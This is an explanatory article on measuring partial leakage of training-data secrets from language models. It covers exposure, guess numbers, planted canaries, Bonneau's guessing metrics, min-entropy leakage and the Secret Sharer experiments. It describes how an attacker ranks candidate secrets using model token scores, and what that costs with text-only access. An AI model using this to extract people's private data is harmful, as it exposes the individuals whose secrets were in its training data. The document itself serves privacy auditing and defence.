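# Measuring partial leakage of secrets from trained models by how easily they can be guessed

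## What partial leakage of a secret means

Language models are trained on very large collections of text, which sometimes contain secrets such as a customer's card number or the door code in somebody's email. A secret is a specific value or fact that someone without authorisation should not be able to recover from the model. Models can recite secrets word for word, which is easy to notice. Partial leakage is harder to notice because the model never outputs the secret but still makes it easier to guess. For example, a person who would have needed 5,000 guesses on average might now need 1,250. Partial leakage is therefore measured by counting the guesses needed to find the secret.

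Most methods for measuring partial leakage are borrowed from other fields. Password researchers measure a password's strength by the number of attempts an attacker would need. Side-channel analysts study timing, power draw and other physical traces that reveal a device's cryptographic key, and they estimate the true key's position in a sorted list of keys. David and Wool (2019), in *Online Password Guessability via Multi-Dimensional Rank Estimation*, treat the two as the same problem. Privacy research on machine learning added tests of what a trained model retains about single training records.

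### How a model's scores put guesses in order

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a digit. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole string follows by multiplying:

Pr(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Suppose an email in the training data ends with "Four-digit code: 7302", a code someone picked at random. The candidate set is all the values the guesser thinks the secret could have taken, here the 10,000 codes from 0000 to 9999. In this invented example, the trained model reads "Four-digit code:" and gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.12. It then gives 3 a probability of 0.11, 0 a probability of 0.10 and 2 a probability of 0.13. Multiplying these gives 7302 a probability of about 0.00017, slightly more than the 0.0001 that a model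 with no preference among digits would give every code.

A guesser can do the same calculation for the other 9,999 codes and sort them all from most to least probable. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) do this at OpenAI with codes of this kind in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. They put commas between the digits so that each digit is a separate token, then score all 10,000 values. Suppose 7302 ranks 1,250th.

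### Rank, guess number and exposure

That place is the code's rank, which is the true secret's position when candidates are sorted by the model's score, with 1 as the best guess. The guess number is how many guesses an attacker needs when trying candidates in a stated order, and it changes with that order. Someone who counts up from 0000 reaches 7302 on guess 7,303, while someone who follows the model's list reaches it on guess 1,250. When the attacker follows the model's list, the guess number equals the rank. The average guess number over secrets is called guessing entropy, which *What can Information Guess?* (2024) describes as perhaps the most popular security metric for side-channel attacks on embedded cryptographic devices.

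Exposure puts the rank on a logarithmic scale. It is log2 of the number of candidates minus log2 of the secret's rank, a definition from Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*. For the code:

log2 10,000 − log2 1,250 = 13.29 − 10.29 = 3 bits

Each bit of exposure halves the number of candidates the guesser has to try, so three bits reduce 10,000 candidates to 1,250. With 10,000 candidates, exposure ranges from 0 for the code ranked last to 13.29 for the code ranked first.

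Exposure is one bit higher than the reduction in expected guessing work. A blind guesser needs about 5,000 tries on average to find one of 10,000 codes, so the model's list has cut the expected work by a factor of four, or 2 bits, while the exposure is 3 bits. The definition omits this one-bit correction for convenience, so a code that the model has never seen has a median exposure of about 1 bit.

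One code at rank 1,250 proves very little, because a random code that was never in the training data ranks that high one time in eight. The evidence comes from many codes together. Schwarzschild and colleagues further trained an open OpenAI model on bank customers' queries, mixing in 64 records with random codes, each repeated four times. In one of three runs of the experiment, the median exposure was 2.86 bits, which corresponds to a rank of roughly 1,380. Without such records in the training data, the median was 0.98 bits. The difference between the two medians measures the leak. This comparison needs matched controls, meaning material that was not in the training data but otherwise resembles the material under test.

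### Why a recitation test reports nothing

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual test for memorised text, which gives a yes or a no. Testers split a training example in two, prompt the model with the beginning, and check whether the output matches the rest. They mostly use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step.

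In the email example, the code's first digit, 7, has a probability of 0.12. If any other digit has 0.13, greedy decoding picks that digit and never produces 7302. The test then returns "no", as it would for a code that was never in the data. Hayes and colleagues show the same thing happening with far stronger memorisation. In their example, greedy decoding produced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token passage correctly, then went wrong because the next correct token was only the second most probable. The yes-or-no test therefore scored the passage as safe. When they instead sampled from the model's 40 most probable tokens at each step, the full passage had a 16.2% chance of appearing in a single attempt, which means it would take about six attempts on average to produce it.

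Sampling doesn't fix the test for the four-digit code. The generation probability, the probability that the model outputs the exact secret in one sampled attempt from a given prompt, is 0.00017. A tester who draws 1,000 samples has about a 16% chance of seeing 7302 at least once, against 10% if the model had learned nothing. Producing the code takes some 5,800 samples on average, which is worse than blind guessing because sampling repeats guesses that have already failed. The sorted list reaches the code in 1,250 guesses. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also uses a version of the test that counts a success when the generation probability reaches a chosen threshold, but any threshold meant to catch real recitation would miss this code.

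The opposite mismatch can also occur. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that a code ranked first may still fail to appear under greedy decoding, and they report rank and greedy decoding results separately.

### When a shorter list helps an attacker

In *The science of guessing*, Bonneau models an attacker who can only ask whether a guessed value is correct. Whether a partial leak does any harm depends largely on who or what checks the guesses, and how many get checked.

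For many secrets, a guesser can check whether each guess is right. Hayes and colleagues note that a guesser can verify phone numbers and card numbers by outside means. A guesser can also test codes on a door keypad. If the keypad has no lockout and each try takes five seconds, trying all 10,000 codes takes almost 14 hours, and trying the first 1,250 takes about an hour and three quarters.

A payment card is stricter. It locks after three wrong PINs, although Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson found in *A birthday present every eleven wallets?* that a thief can typically get six tries, because cash machines and payment requests use separate counters. A rank of 1,250 doesn't help a thief who has six tries. By contrast, a thief who has stolen a file of hashed passwords (scrambled so that guesses can be checked against them but the passwords can't be read) can test unlimited guesses on a private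 computer. The leak doesn't help there either, because the thief can easily try all 10,000 candidates. A leak matters most when the number of guesses the attacker can make lies between the guess number with the model and the guess number without it. If a long password would take eight months to crack offline, a 3-bit leak cuts that to one month.

As Bonneau explains, an attacker who is content to break some accounts out of many can try the most likely values on all of them and give up on those that don't open. If the attacker has 10,000 cards with random PINs, six blind guesses on each will open about six cards. If a model's ordering puts the true PIN in the first six places for one card in a hundred, the attacker opens 100, even though the typical card's PIN is still ranked around 1,250. This is a reason to look at the whole spread of ranks, which the guess-number curve shows by plotting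 the share of secrets recovered within B guesses against B.

The leak may also be only one of several clues an attacker has. Bonneau and colleagues estimated that six guesses succeed against 1.9% of banking PINs when the thief knows nothing about the owner, and 8.2% when the thief knows the owner's date of birth, which nearly everyone carries in the same wallet as the card. David and Wool describe how side-channel attackers collect probabilities for separate parts of a key, multiply them, and try whole keys in decreasing order of the product. Suppose someone has watched the owner of the door code press 7 and then 3, which leaves a hundred candidates. If the codes ahead of 7302 on the model's list were spread evenly, 7302 now stands about 12th or 13th among those candidates, while a guesser without the model would need 50 tries on average.

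In other cases the leak can be ignored, at least as a guessing risk:

- Nobody will confirm a guess. The attacker is left with a slightly better hunch.
- There is one target, and the lock closes long before the guess number.
- The secret is very long. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US government's standards for digital identity, oblige services to limit failed attempts on login codes they send out if the code is shorter than 64 bits. Take 3 bits from a random 64-bit secret and more than two billion billion candidates are left.
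- The secret has expired. Under the same NIST rules a login code of that kind lasts at most ten minutes, so any that turn up in training data are long dead.

### How well the guesser knows the candidates

The four-digit code is an unusually convenient secret because it was drawn at random from a known list. Every candidate was equally likely beforehand, so any systematic advantage for the true code must come from the model. Some random secrets, though, have too many possible values to score them all. Schwarzschild and colleagues also used alphanumeric codes with 2⁴³ possible values, and ranked each true code against a sample of 19,999 others.

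Real personal data have a known format, but some values are more common than others. When Bonneau and colleagues extracted the four-digit strings from 32 million leaked passwords, 1234 made up 3.7% of them and the rarest string, 8439, made up 0.0006%. A guesser without the model would try 1234 first, so a model that ranks 1234 first may have revealed nothing about a person who has that PIN. The evaluator also chooses the size of the list here. *TRAP* (2026) measures exposure for real personal values by ranking the true value among up to 63 others of the same type from the same collection of text, which caps exposure at 6 bits. Three bits on that scale means eighth place out of 64, which is not comparable with three bits out of 13.29.

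When a secret is a fact stated in free text, there may be no list of possible answers to rank. Suppose the secret is that a named employee is leaving because of an illness. A writer could phrase that in hundreds of ways, and the model spreads its probability over all of them. The wrong answers could be other illnesses, other reasons for leaving, or other employees. The tester has to invent them, and the rank depends on which ones the tester includes. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider their codes reasonable stand-ins for social security numbers or addresses, but say it is a bigger leap to assume that abstract facts about a person behave the same way.

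### What the guesser can see, and where the secret is

Sorting the list requires scores, which not everyone can get. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) describes access ranging from text alone, to the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, to the scores of every token. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) surveyed 14 large vendors of model access and found that eight returned token scores in practice. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) reports that token scores remain unavailable for many proprietary models.

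The attack is still possible with text-only access, but it needs many more queries. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimates a token's probability by sampling the same continuation repeatedly and counting how often the token appears. Rough estimates are enough for that method because it pools many texts and needs only an approximately correct order. Guessing a single code requires more precision. To sort all 10,000 codes, a guesser needs the digit probabilities at 1,111 points: one before the first digit, ten after it, a hundred after the second and a thousand after the third. This takes 1,111 queries with full scores but about 1.1 million with text alone, because distinguishing a probability of 0.12 from 0.10 takes roughly 1,000 samples at each point. The interface must also let the guesser supply the beginning of the answer.

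The last distinction is between secrets in a model's weights and secrets in its prompt. A code from the training data leaves a trace in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who uses the model can probe for it. The prompt is the text the model receives while it is working, which may include a user's calendar or passwords. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) studies secrets in the prompt, with an attacker who sees only sampled text. Confusing the two makes a measurement unreliable. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained models on records that showed the code in both the prompt and the answer. The models copied every code they were shown, but when the code was hidden from the prompt, median exposure was still below 1.2 bits after 64 repetitions, close to chance.

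## Choosing the attacker and the number to report

People usually want a single number from a guess-number curve. The right one depends on how many guesses the attacker can make, and a badly chosen one can hide a serious leak.

### Leaks A and B

Suppose a model has trained on many records, each containing a different person's random four-digit code. For each person, an attacker tries codes from most to least likely according to the model. In leak A, 1% of the people's codes rank first, and the other 99% rank at random among the 10,000 possible codes, as if the model had not trained on them. In leak B, every person's code ranks at random within the top half of the list.

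With no leak, the mean guess number is 5,000.5. Leak A lowers it by 1%:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 5,000.5 = 4,950.5

Leak B halves it, to 2,500.5, so by this figure leak B is much the worse. The chance that the first guess is right points the other way. With no leak it is 0.01%. Leak A raises it about a hundredfold, to 1.01%, while leak B only doubles it, to 0.02%. The full curves look like this:

| Guesses per code | Recovered with no leak | Recovered under leak A | Recovered under leak B |
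|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 1.03% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 1.10% | 0.20% |
| 100 | 1.00% | 1.99% | 2.00% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| 5,000 | 50.0% | 50.5% | 100% |

The curves for A and B cross at about 99 guesses. Leak A is more dangerous for people whose codes are protected by a strict lockout, and leak B is more dangerous when an attacker can test thousands of codes.

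NIST lets services allow at most 100 consecutive wrong attempts on an account, and at most 10 on a PIN that unlocks a login device such as a security key. At 10 guesses, leak A is more than five times as damaging as leak B, and at 100 they are equally damaging. NIST also advises services to reset the count of failures once the real user logs in, so an attacker who spreads guesses over months can make well over 100, at which point leak B does more harm.

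Median exposure, the figure quoted earlier for the bank-query experiment, would barely reveal leak A. It is 1.01 bits under leak A, 1.00 with no leak and 2.00 under leak B. A sample of 64 codes, the size used in that experiment, would also contain no fully exposed codes about half the time.

### Metrics for an attacker who stops early

Bonneau sets out three metrics for attackers who give up on the hardest targets. All three metrics are calculated from the probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th most common password. For a leak from a model, pᵢ can stand for the share of secrets at rank i.

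The simplest metric is the success rate within β guesses:

λ(β) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_β

The height of the guess-number curve at β guesses is a suitable number to report when the attacker faces a lockout. Bonneau considers 10 guesses a reasonable benchmark for online attacks, but notes that limits vary widely between services and that many services set none.

The α-work-factor reads the same curve in the other direction. It gives the number of guesses an attacker must allow per target to recover a share α of the secrets:

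μ(α) = the smallest m for which p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ ≥ α

Recovering half the codes takes 5,000 guesses per code with no leak, 4,950 under leak A and 2,500 under leak B. The attacker won't spend all of those guesses on every code, though, because a correct guess ends the search. Bonneau therefore adds α-guesswork, the expected number of guesses the attacker actually makes per target. Write m for μ(α), and s for the share of secrets recovered after m guesses:

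G(α) = (1 − s) × m + (1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + m × pₘ)

The first term covers the codes still unguessed after m guesses, and the bracket covers those guessed sooner. For an attacker who aims to guess half the codes, α-guesswork is 3,750 guesses per code with no leak, 3,688 under leak A and 1,875 under leak B.

Percentages and guess counts are awkward to compare, so Bonneau converts all three metrics to an effective key length in bits. The conversion asks how long a list of equally likely values would have to be to resist the same attack equally well, and takes log2 of that length:

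- for success within β guesses, log2(β / λ(β))
- for the α-work-factor, log2(m / s)
- for α-guesswork, log2(2 × G(α) / s − 1) − log2(2 − s)

The subtraction at the end of the last formula corrects for the attacker stopping early. Without it, a list of equally likely values would appear longer when the attacker aimed for a lower success rate.

With no leak, the effective key length of the four-digit code is 13.29 bits for every attacker. Under leak B it is 12.29 bits for any number of guesses up to 5,000. Under leak A it rises with the number of guesses, from 6.63 bits for one guess to 9.83 for ten, 12.29 for a hundred and 13.16 for a thousand. A code under leak A is therefore about as hard to guess as a random two-digit code for an attacker with one guess, and nearly as hard as a four-digit code with no leak for an attacker with a thousand.

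The measured strength of real secrets also depends on the attacker. Bonneau studied the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo users and found that they offered fewer than 10 bits of security against online guessing and about 20 bits against an offline search. The estimated α-work-factor was 17.7 bits for an attacker who wanted a quarter of the accounts, 22.0 for half and 27.1 for three quarters. Bonneau also cites proofs that the gap between two such figures can be arbitrarily large, so the figure for one α can't replace the figures for others.

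### Shannon entropy and the mean guess number

Three older measures reduce guessing difficulty to one number, whatever the attacker's budget:

- Shannon entropy, H = −(p₁ log2 p₁ + p₂ log2 p₂ + …)
- min-entropy, −log2 p₁
- guessing entropy, the mean guess number, 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + …

When all 10,000 codes are equally likely, Shannon entropy and min-entropy are both 13.29 bits, and the mean guess number converts to the same figure. The three measures differ once some places on the list are more likely than others.

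Bonneau objects that Shannon entropy measures roughly how many yes-or-no questions a guesser needs when each question can be about any set of values, such as "is the code below 5000?" Such questions would find a four-digit code in 14 steps, but a keypad accepts only whole codes. Leak A lowers Shannon entropy by 0.05 bits and leak B lowers it by a full bit, yet someone with a single try is 50 times as likely to succeed with leak A as with leak B. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) similarly objects that mutual information, the drop in Shannon entropy from seeing the leaked data, doesn't account for the probability that an adversary guesses correctly.

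The mean guess number describes the right game, but it assumes an attacker who never gives up. Bonneau illustrates the problem with passwords leaked from the gaming website RockYou in 2009. Over twenty of its 32 million users, more than one in 2²¹, appear to have chosen random 128-bit strings. Guessing such a string takes about 2¹²⁷ attempts on average, so those few users alone push the mean for the whole site to at least 2¹⁰⁶. That mean doesn't reflect the risk to the other users. Most of the cracking studies that Bonneau surveyed broke between 20% and 50% of accounts with lists of about a million to a billion guesses.

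A leakage test can have the same problem if it pools secrets of different lengths. Averaging the guess counts for four-digit codes with those for codes that have 2⁴³ possible values would give a mean in the trillions, whatever happened to the short ones. If all the codes have four digits, the problem is instead that a few fully exposed codes barely change the mean. Exposing a code completely saves an attacker about 5,000 guesses at most, so fully exposing 1% of the codes can't lower the mean by more than 1%.

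Both Shannon entropy and the mean also depend on the rarest values, which makes them hard to estimate from a sample.

### Min-entropy leakage

Quantitative information flow is the study of how many bits a program's visible output reveals about a secret input. Researchers used to count those bits with Shannon entropy. In 2009 Geoffrey Smith argued against this using two short programs. Aarhus University's lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduce the pages containing his argument.

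Two programs each receive a random 64-bit secret. The first prints the whole secret if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise prints the number 1. The second always prints only the last nine bits. By Shannon entropy, the second program leaks slightly more, 9 bits against 8.17. But someone who sees its output has only one chance in 2⁵⁵ of guessing the secret in one try, while someone who sees the first program's output can do so at least one time in eight.

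Smith's alternative starts from what he calls vulnerability, the probability that the best single guess is correct. Min-entropy is log2 of one over the vulnerability, and min-entropy leakage is the amount by which the output reduces it:

leakage = log2(vulnerability after the leak / vulnerability before it)

The vulnerability after the leak is the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try, averaged over everything the attacker might observe. Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the leak raises that chance. Leak A multiplies the chance by 101, which is 6.66 bits, and leak B doubles it, which is 1 bit. For random codes, min-entropy leakage equals the drop in Bonneau's effective key length at one guess. Aarhus University now teaches min-entropy as the consensus definition.

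The success rate of a single guess is useful even when the attacker gets several, because, as Smith points out, m guesses can succeed at most m times as often as one. A low one-guess rate therefore puts a low ceiling on the success rate for any small number of guesses. This ceiling is safe to rely on but can be far too high. Under leak B, the ceiling for ten guesses is 0.2%, which is exactly the true rate. Under leak A, it is 10.1%, about nine times the true rate of 1.1%.

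Smith also points out that min-entropy leakage can't distinguish the all-or-nothing program from one that always prints everything except the secret's last three bits, since both leak about 61 bits. An attacker with eight guesses would prefer the second program, which always leaves eight candidates. An attacker who sets off an alarm with one wrong guess might prefer the all-or-nothing program, because its output shows when the attacker can be certain of the secret.

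Leak A has the same ambiguity. The model might give the exposed codes a probability near 1 and every other code about 0.0001. An attacker with 10,000 targets could then pick out the 100 exposed ones and open them with 100 guesses. Alternatively, the top candidate might have much the same score on every list, and the attacker would have to try it on all 10,000 targets to open about 101. The ranks, the curve and the min-entropy leakage are identical in the two cases, so a tester who records only ranks can't tell them apart. Keeping the scores as well distinguishes them and takes no extra effort.

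One way to report the difference is to measure the leakage from each observation separately. *Information Density Bounds for Privacy* (2024) discusses maximal guesswork leakage, which compares the guessing effort before and after a leak, and a pointwise version defined for each possible output. If the score reveals an exposed code, the attacker's expected effort for that person falls from 5,000.5 guesses to about one, a drop that an average over everybody would hide.

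### How far a small leak can help a guesser

Sometimes an evaluator can limit the information that leaks, for instance by adding noise to a device's power signal, but can't run the attack. The evaluator then needs a theorem that relates the number of bits leaked to the number of guesses an attacker would need.

*What can Information Guess?* gives such a result for the mean guess number. For a secret with N equally likely values and a small leak of I bits, measured by Shannon entropy, the mean can fall by at most about

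N × √(I × ln 2 / 6)

For the four-digit code, a leak of 0.01 bits could lower the mean by up to 340 guesses out of 5,000. This maximum grows roughly with the square root of the leak, so a defender who cuts the leak a hundredfold, to 0.0001 bits, reduces the possible advantage only tenfold, to 34 guesses. The worst case is a leak that makes each place on the list slightly less likely than the one above it, by the same factor throughout. Leak A has a very different shape, and its 0.05 bits save an attacker an average of only 50 guesses of the roughly 780 possible.

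For a secret with only two possible values, such as whether a named person has a certain illness, the same theorem also limits the success of the first guess, because the mean guess number is 1 plus the chance that the first guess is wrong. A leak of 0.01 bits can raise the chance that the first guess is right from 50% to about 56%.

With longer lists, limiting Shannon information protects much less against a lucky first guess. Smith considers Fano's inequality, which turns remaining Shannon entropy into a minimum chance of error. For a program that reveals five bits of a random 32-bit number, the inequality guarantees only that a single guess fails at least 81% of the time. The guess actually succeeds about once in 134 million tries. No general bound based on Shannon entropy can be much tighter, because Fano's inequality is nearly exact for all-or-nothing leaks. With 10,000 codes, leak B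 reveals one bit and gives a first-guess success rate of 0.02%. A leak that left 11.4% of the codes in first place and scattered the rest evenly would also reveal one bit, but its first-guess success rate would be about 11.4%, or 570 times as high.

First-guess success and the mean guess number constrain each other just as loosely. Bounds in *What can Information Guess?* imply that a first-guess success of 1.01% on 10,000 codes is compatible with any mean from about 50 to 4,950.5. Leak A's mean is at the top of that range. For a first-guess success of 0.02%, the range is 2,500.5 to 5,000, and leak B's mean is at the bottom. If a tester publishes only one of the two figures, readers can't work out the other.

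### What Massey-type inequalities guarantee

In 1994 James Massey proved that a secret with Shannon entropy H of at least 2 bits has a mean guess number of at least 2^(H−2) + 1. Tănăsescu, Choudary and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotically Optimal Massey-Like Inequality on Guessing Entropy*, showed that the best possible bound of this form for large H is

mean guess number ≥ 2^H / e + 1/2

where e is about 2.718. Its attraction is speed. The Shannon entropies of independent parts simply add up, so an evaluator can bound the mean for a 16-byte encryption key by working on one byte at a time. Computing the true mean would mean sorting a list of 2¹²⁸ keys.

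The inequality gives only a loose bound on the mean number of guesses, and that mean may not matter. With no leak, it guarantees a mean of at least 3,679 guesses for a four-digit code, while the true mean is 5,000.5, so it can't confirm that a small leak is small. The curve in *What can Information Guess?* fixes this for lists of known length, because it gives exactly 5,000.5 when nothing has leaked.

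Inequalities of this type bound the mean number of guesses, so they give no guarantee against an attacker who stops early. Suppose half of all users choose the same password and every other user chooses a random 128-bit string. The Shannon entropy is 65 bits, and the inequality guarantees a mean of more than 10¹⁹ guesses, but an attacker who tries the common password first opens half the accounts with one guess. Bonneau describes the general result. For any target share of accounts below 100% and any number of bits, there is a distribution for which the effort needed to reach that share is lower than both the Shannon entropy and the mean guessing effort by that many bits.

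Shannon entropy becomes more informative when a secret is long and leaks a little, independently, at every position. If h is the Shannon entropy remaining per symbol, almost all secrets of n symbols take roughly 2^(nh) guesses. The chance of succeeding with exponentially fewer guesses falls exponentially as the secret gets longer. Girish, Motter and Telatar (2026) derived the rate of this fall in *Tail Exponents of Conditional Guesswork via the Method of Types*.

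Real secrets may be too short for this to be reassuring. For example, suppose an attacker has a separate clue about each bit of a random 64-bit key, and each clue is right three times in four. The remaining Shannon entropy is 51.9 bits. If the leak had instead revealed 12 bits and hidden the other 52, 2³² guesses (about four billion) would find the key about once in a million attempts. With a clue about every bit, the attacker first tries the keys that contradict the fewest clues, and the same number of guesses succeeds about 1% of the time. Without any clues, the chance would be one in four billion.

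### Matching the number to the attacker

As the comparison of leaks A and B shows, evaluators can overlook the more dangerous leak by assuming an offline search, which they often do because it seems cautious. Offline attacks are also less common than people think. Florencio, Herley and van Oorschot found in *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research* that offline attacks on passwords featured in only a minority of the breaches reported at the time. They also describe a "don't care" region, discussed in *Pushing on String*, where a password is stronger than it needs to be against online guessing but too weak to resist an offline search. Extra strength within that region makes no difference, and neither does a leak that leaves the password inside it, so testers should report results at the budgets attackers really have.

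An attacker who has many targets and doesn't care which secrets they recover wants to use as few guesses as possible per secret recovered. That number is the lowest value of G(α) / s across all stopping points. Under leak A, the attacker should try only the top candidate on each target, which recovers one secret per 99 guesses. Under leak B, that approach takes 5,000 guesses per secret, while guessing each secret correctly before moving to the next target takes 2,500.

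The table shows these choices applied to the 10,000 random codes. When the attacker is unknown, it is best to publish the whole curve.

| Attacker | Number to report | No leak | Leak A | Leak B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try | First-guess success, λ(1), or its growth in bits as min-entropy leakage | 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.02% |
| A few online tries | Success within the lockout limit, λ(β), here with β = 10 | 0.10% | 1.10% | 0.20% |
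| Large offline search | Guesses for a chosen chance of success, μ(α), here with α = 50% | 5,000 | 4,950 | 2,500 |
| Search that never gives up | Mean guess number | 5,000.5 | 4,950.5 | 2,500.5 |
| Many targets, any of which will do | Fewest guesses per secret recovered, G(α) / s | 5,000 | 99 | 2,500 |

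## Planting secrets in training data and ranking them afterwards

To draw a guess-number curve, a tester has to know which secrets were in the training data and what other values they could have taken. With real secrets, testers seldom know either. Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Secret Sharer* by adding artificial records, which they called canaries, to the training data. Each canary contained a randomly chosen secret. After training a model on this data, they checked how high the secrets ranked among the possible values.

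### The procedure

With the four-digit code as the secret, the steps are as follows.

1. Choose a format and a random space. The format is the fixed text around the secret, such as an email from an invented person that ends "Four-digit code:". The random space is the set of values the secret can take, here all 10,000 codes. Carlini and colleagues found that the wording of the format made little difference, but that the random space mattered. Values unlike anything else in the data come closer to the worst case, and ordinary-looking values come closer to the average case.
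2. Draw the secrets at random, with every value equally likely, so that none has a head start.
3. Hold back references, which are values from the same random draw that never enter the training data. If the tester ranks all 10,000 codes, the codes that no canary uses serve as references.
4. Insert each canary a set number of times. Some might appear once and others ten or a hundred times, to show how leakage grows with repetition. Schwarzschild and colleagues removed an ordinary example for every canary they added, which kept the total amount of training the same.
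5. Train the model exactly as the developer will train the real one. Carlini and colleagues recommend a separate test model with identical settings. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, prefer to plant canaries in the run that produces the final model. This saves the cost of a second run and tests the model that people will actually use.
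6. Score every candidate in the same context. The tester gives the model the canary record up to the code, then computes the probability of each of the 10,000 codes at that point. Scores from different contexts aren't comparable. As Carlini and colleagues point out, any decent model of English finds "Mary had a little lamb" more probable than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data.
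7. Find the true code's rank, convert it to exposure, and compare the canaries' exposures with what unleaked secrets would score.

### Three ways to find the rank

The surest way to measure exposure is to score every candidate, which gives an exact value. Schwarzschild and colleagues did this with their four-digit codes, for which the maximum exposure is 13.29 bits. Carlini and colleagues did it for all one billion possible values of a nine-digit number, for which the maximum is 29.9 bits. They estimated that scoring every possible 16-digit card number would take 4,100 years on one graphics processor.

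If the list is too long, the tester can rank the true secret against a random sample of references:

exposure ≈ −log2(share of the sample that scores at least as well as the true secret)

The maximum is now log2 of the sample size. Schwarzschild and colleagues ranked long alphanumeric codes among 20,000 candidates, so their maximum was 14.29 bits. A code that came first in that sample might still have hundreds of millions of codes ahead of it on the full list.

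Carlini and colleagues also extrapolated beyond the sample. They converted each candidate's probability to its log-perplexity, which is −log2 of the probability, so more probable candidates have lower values. They then fitted a skew-normal curve to the references' values, which form a lopsided bell shape. The area under the curve to the left of the true secret's value estimates the share of candidates more probable than the secret, and −log2 of that area estimates the exposure.

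This estimate has no maximum, so it can distinguish a canary that barely ranks first from one that is far ahead. It can also be impossibly high. One nine-digit canary had an estimated exposure of 31.0 bits, although ranking first gives an exposure of only 29.9. The curve passed a test of fit on a million samples, but that is too few to show much about the fit in the one-in-a-billion tail, where a highly exposed secret would fall. In another experiment, with about 2³⁰ candidates, Carlini and colleagues searched the model for its most probable candidate. The search always found the canary when the estimate was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31, so an estimate of 30.5 bits did not mean that the canary ranked first.

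| Method | Largest exposure it can resolve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score every candidate | log2 of the number of candidates | 13.29 bits for four-digit codes |
| Rank against a sample | log2 of the sample size | 14.29 bits for 20,000 candidates |
| Fit a skew-normal curve | No limit, but extrapolated | 31.0 bits for a nine-digit number |

### What an unleaked secret scores

A secret that the model knows nothing about is equally likely to land anywhere on the list, which is why its median exposure is 1 bit and not 0. A quarter of such secrets score at least 2 bits. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, works out that the mean is about 1.44 bits, by averaging the exposure over every rank from 1 to N:

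mean exposure = log2 N − (log2 N!) / N ≈ 1 / ln 2 ≈ 1.44

The mean is above the median because a few secrets rank near the top by chance and score 10 bits or more, while no secret can score below 0.

These baselines hold even if the model gives some digits much higher probability than others, because the tester drew the codes independently of those probabilities. They don't hold for PINs or passwords that people chose.

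Jagielski prefers the median to the mean because a few extreme canaries can move the mean a lot. But sometimes those few canaries are the whole leak. In leak A, for example, the median barely changes, while the 99th percentile rises from 6.64 bits to 13.29. Measuring the 99th percentile requires many canaries, however.

### The Secret Sharer experiments

Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to 5 MB of financial news and trained a model with about 600,000 parameters to predict the text one character at a time. After training, that number ranked first among all billion possibilities, and the runners-up were near-copies such as 281265117. Rank doesn't measure near misses, so a model's best guess can have eight of nine digits right without improving the secret's rank.

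Overtraining alone does not explain the memorisation. In a run on a tenth of the data, exposure reached 3 bits after one pass and 8 bits after three. In another run it peaked when the model's error on unseen text was lowest. Carlini and colleagues could still extract the canaries after applying standard remedies for overtraining, such as penalising large weights. They found that training settings did affect memorisation. They trained many word-level models on Wikipedia text, each with a canary of eight random words that appeared five times. The most accurate model memorised the canary well enough for extraction, while others with similar accuracy memorised it much less.

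A test of whether real secrets also leak used emails from the energy company Enron, which a US regulator had published during an investigation. A separate model was trained on the emails of each employee who had sent a card number or social security number. The ten secrets reported had exposures from 10 to 52 bits. A search that always extends the most probable partial string recovered three of them, two card numbers and a social security number. The other seven are examples of partial leakage. The least exposed was a social security number at 10 bits, which ranks around millionth among a billion possibilities, so only an offline search could reach it.

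Carlini and colleagues ran their largest test on Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on the emails of millions of users. The canaries were strings of five or seven random words. An attacker would know the first two and last two, leaving one or three to guess. Canaries that appeared only once or a few times in a billion sequences showed no sign of leaking. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only 10 bits, and they could not extract the phrase. An exposure of 10 bits still leaves billions of candidates when three words are unknown, but only a few dozen when one is. They concluded that Google could keep private phrases out of the model by limiting how much it learned from unique sequences or from any small group of users.

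Among the defences they tested, only differential privacy eliminated the problem. Differential privacy is a guarantee that limits how much one training record can change a model's behaviour, and a smaller value of its parameter, epsilon, means less possible leakage. The training program caps each example's influence on every update and adds random noise. With ordinary training, the nine-digit canary's estimated exposure was 31.0 bits. In six private models with epsilons from 0.65 to a billion, it was between 1.1 and 3.2 bits. An epsilon of a billion guarantees nothing useful, so even slight noise and capping helped a great deal. The cost in accuracy was modest, with a test loss of 1.26 for the best private model against 1.17 for the ordinary one. Each model had only one canary, so the differences among the private models mean little. An unseen canary scores 3.2 bits or more about one time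 in nine. (Jagielski also derives a minimum epsilon from the median exposure, a conversion that belongs with membership inference.)

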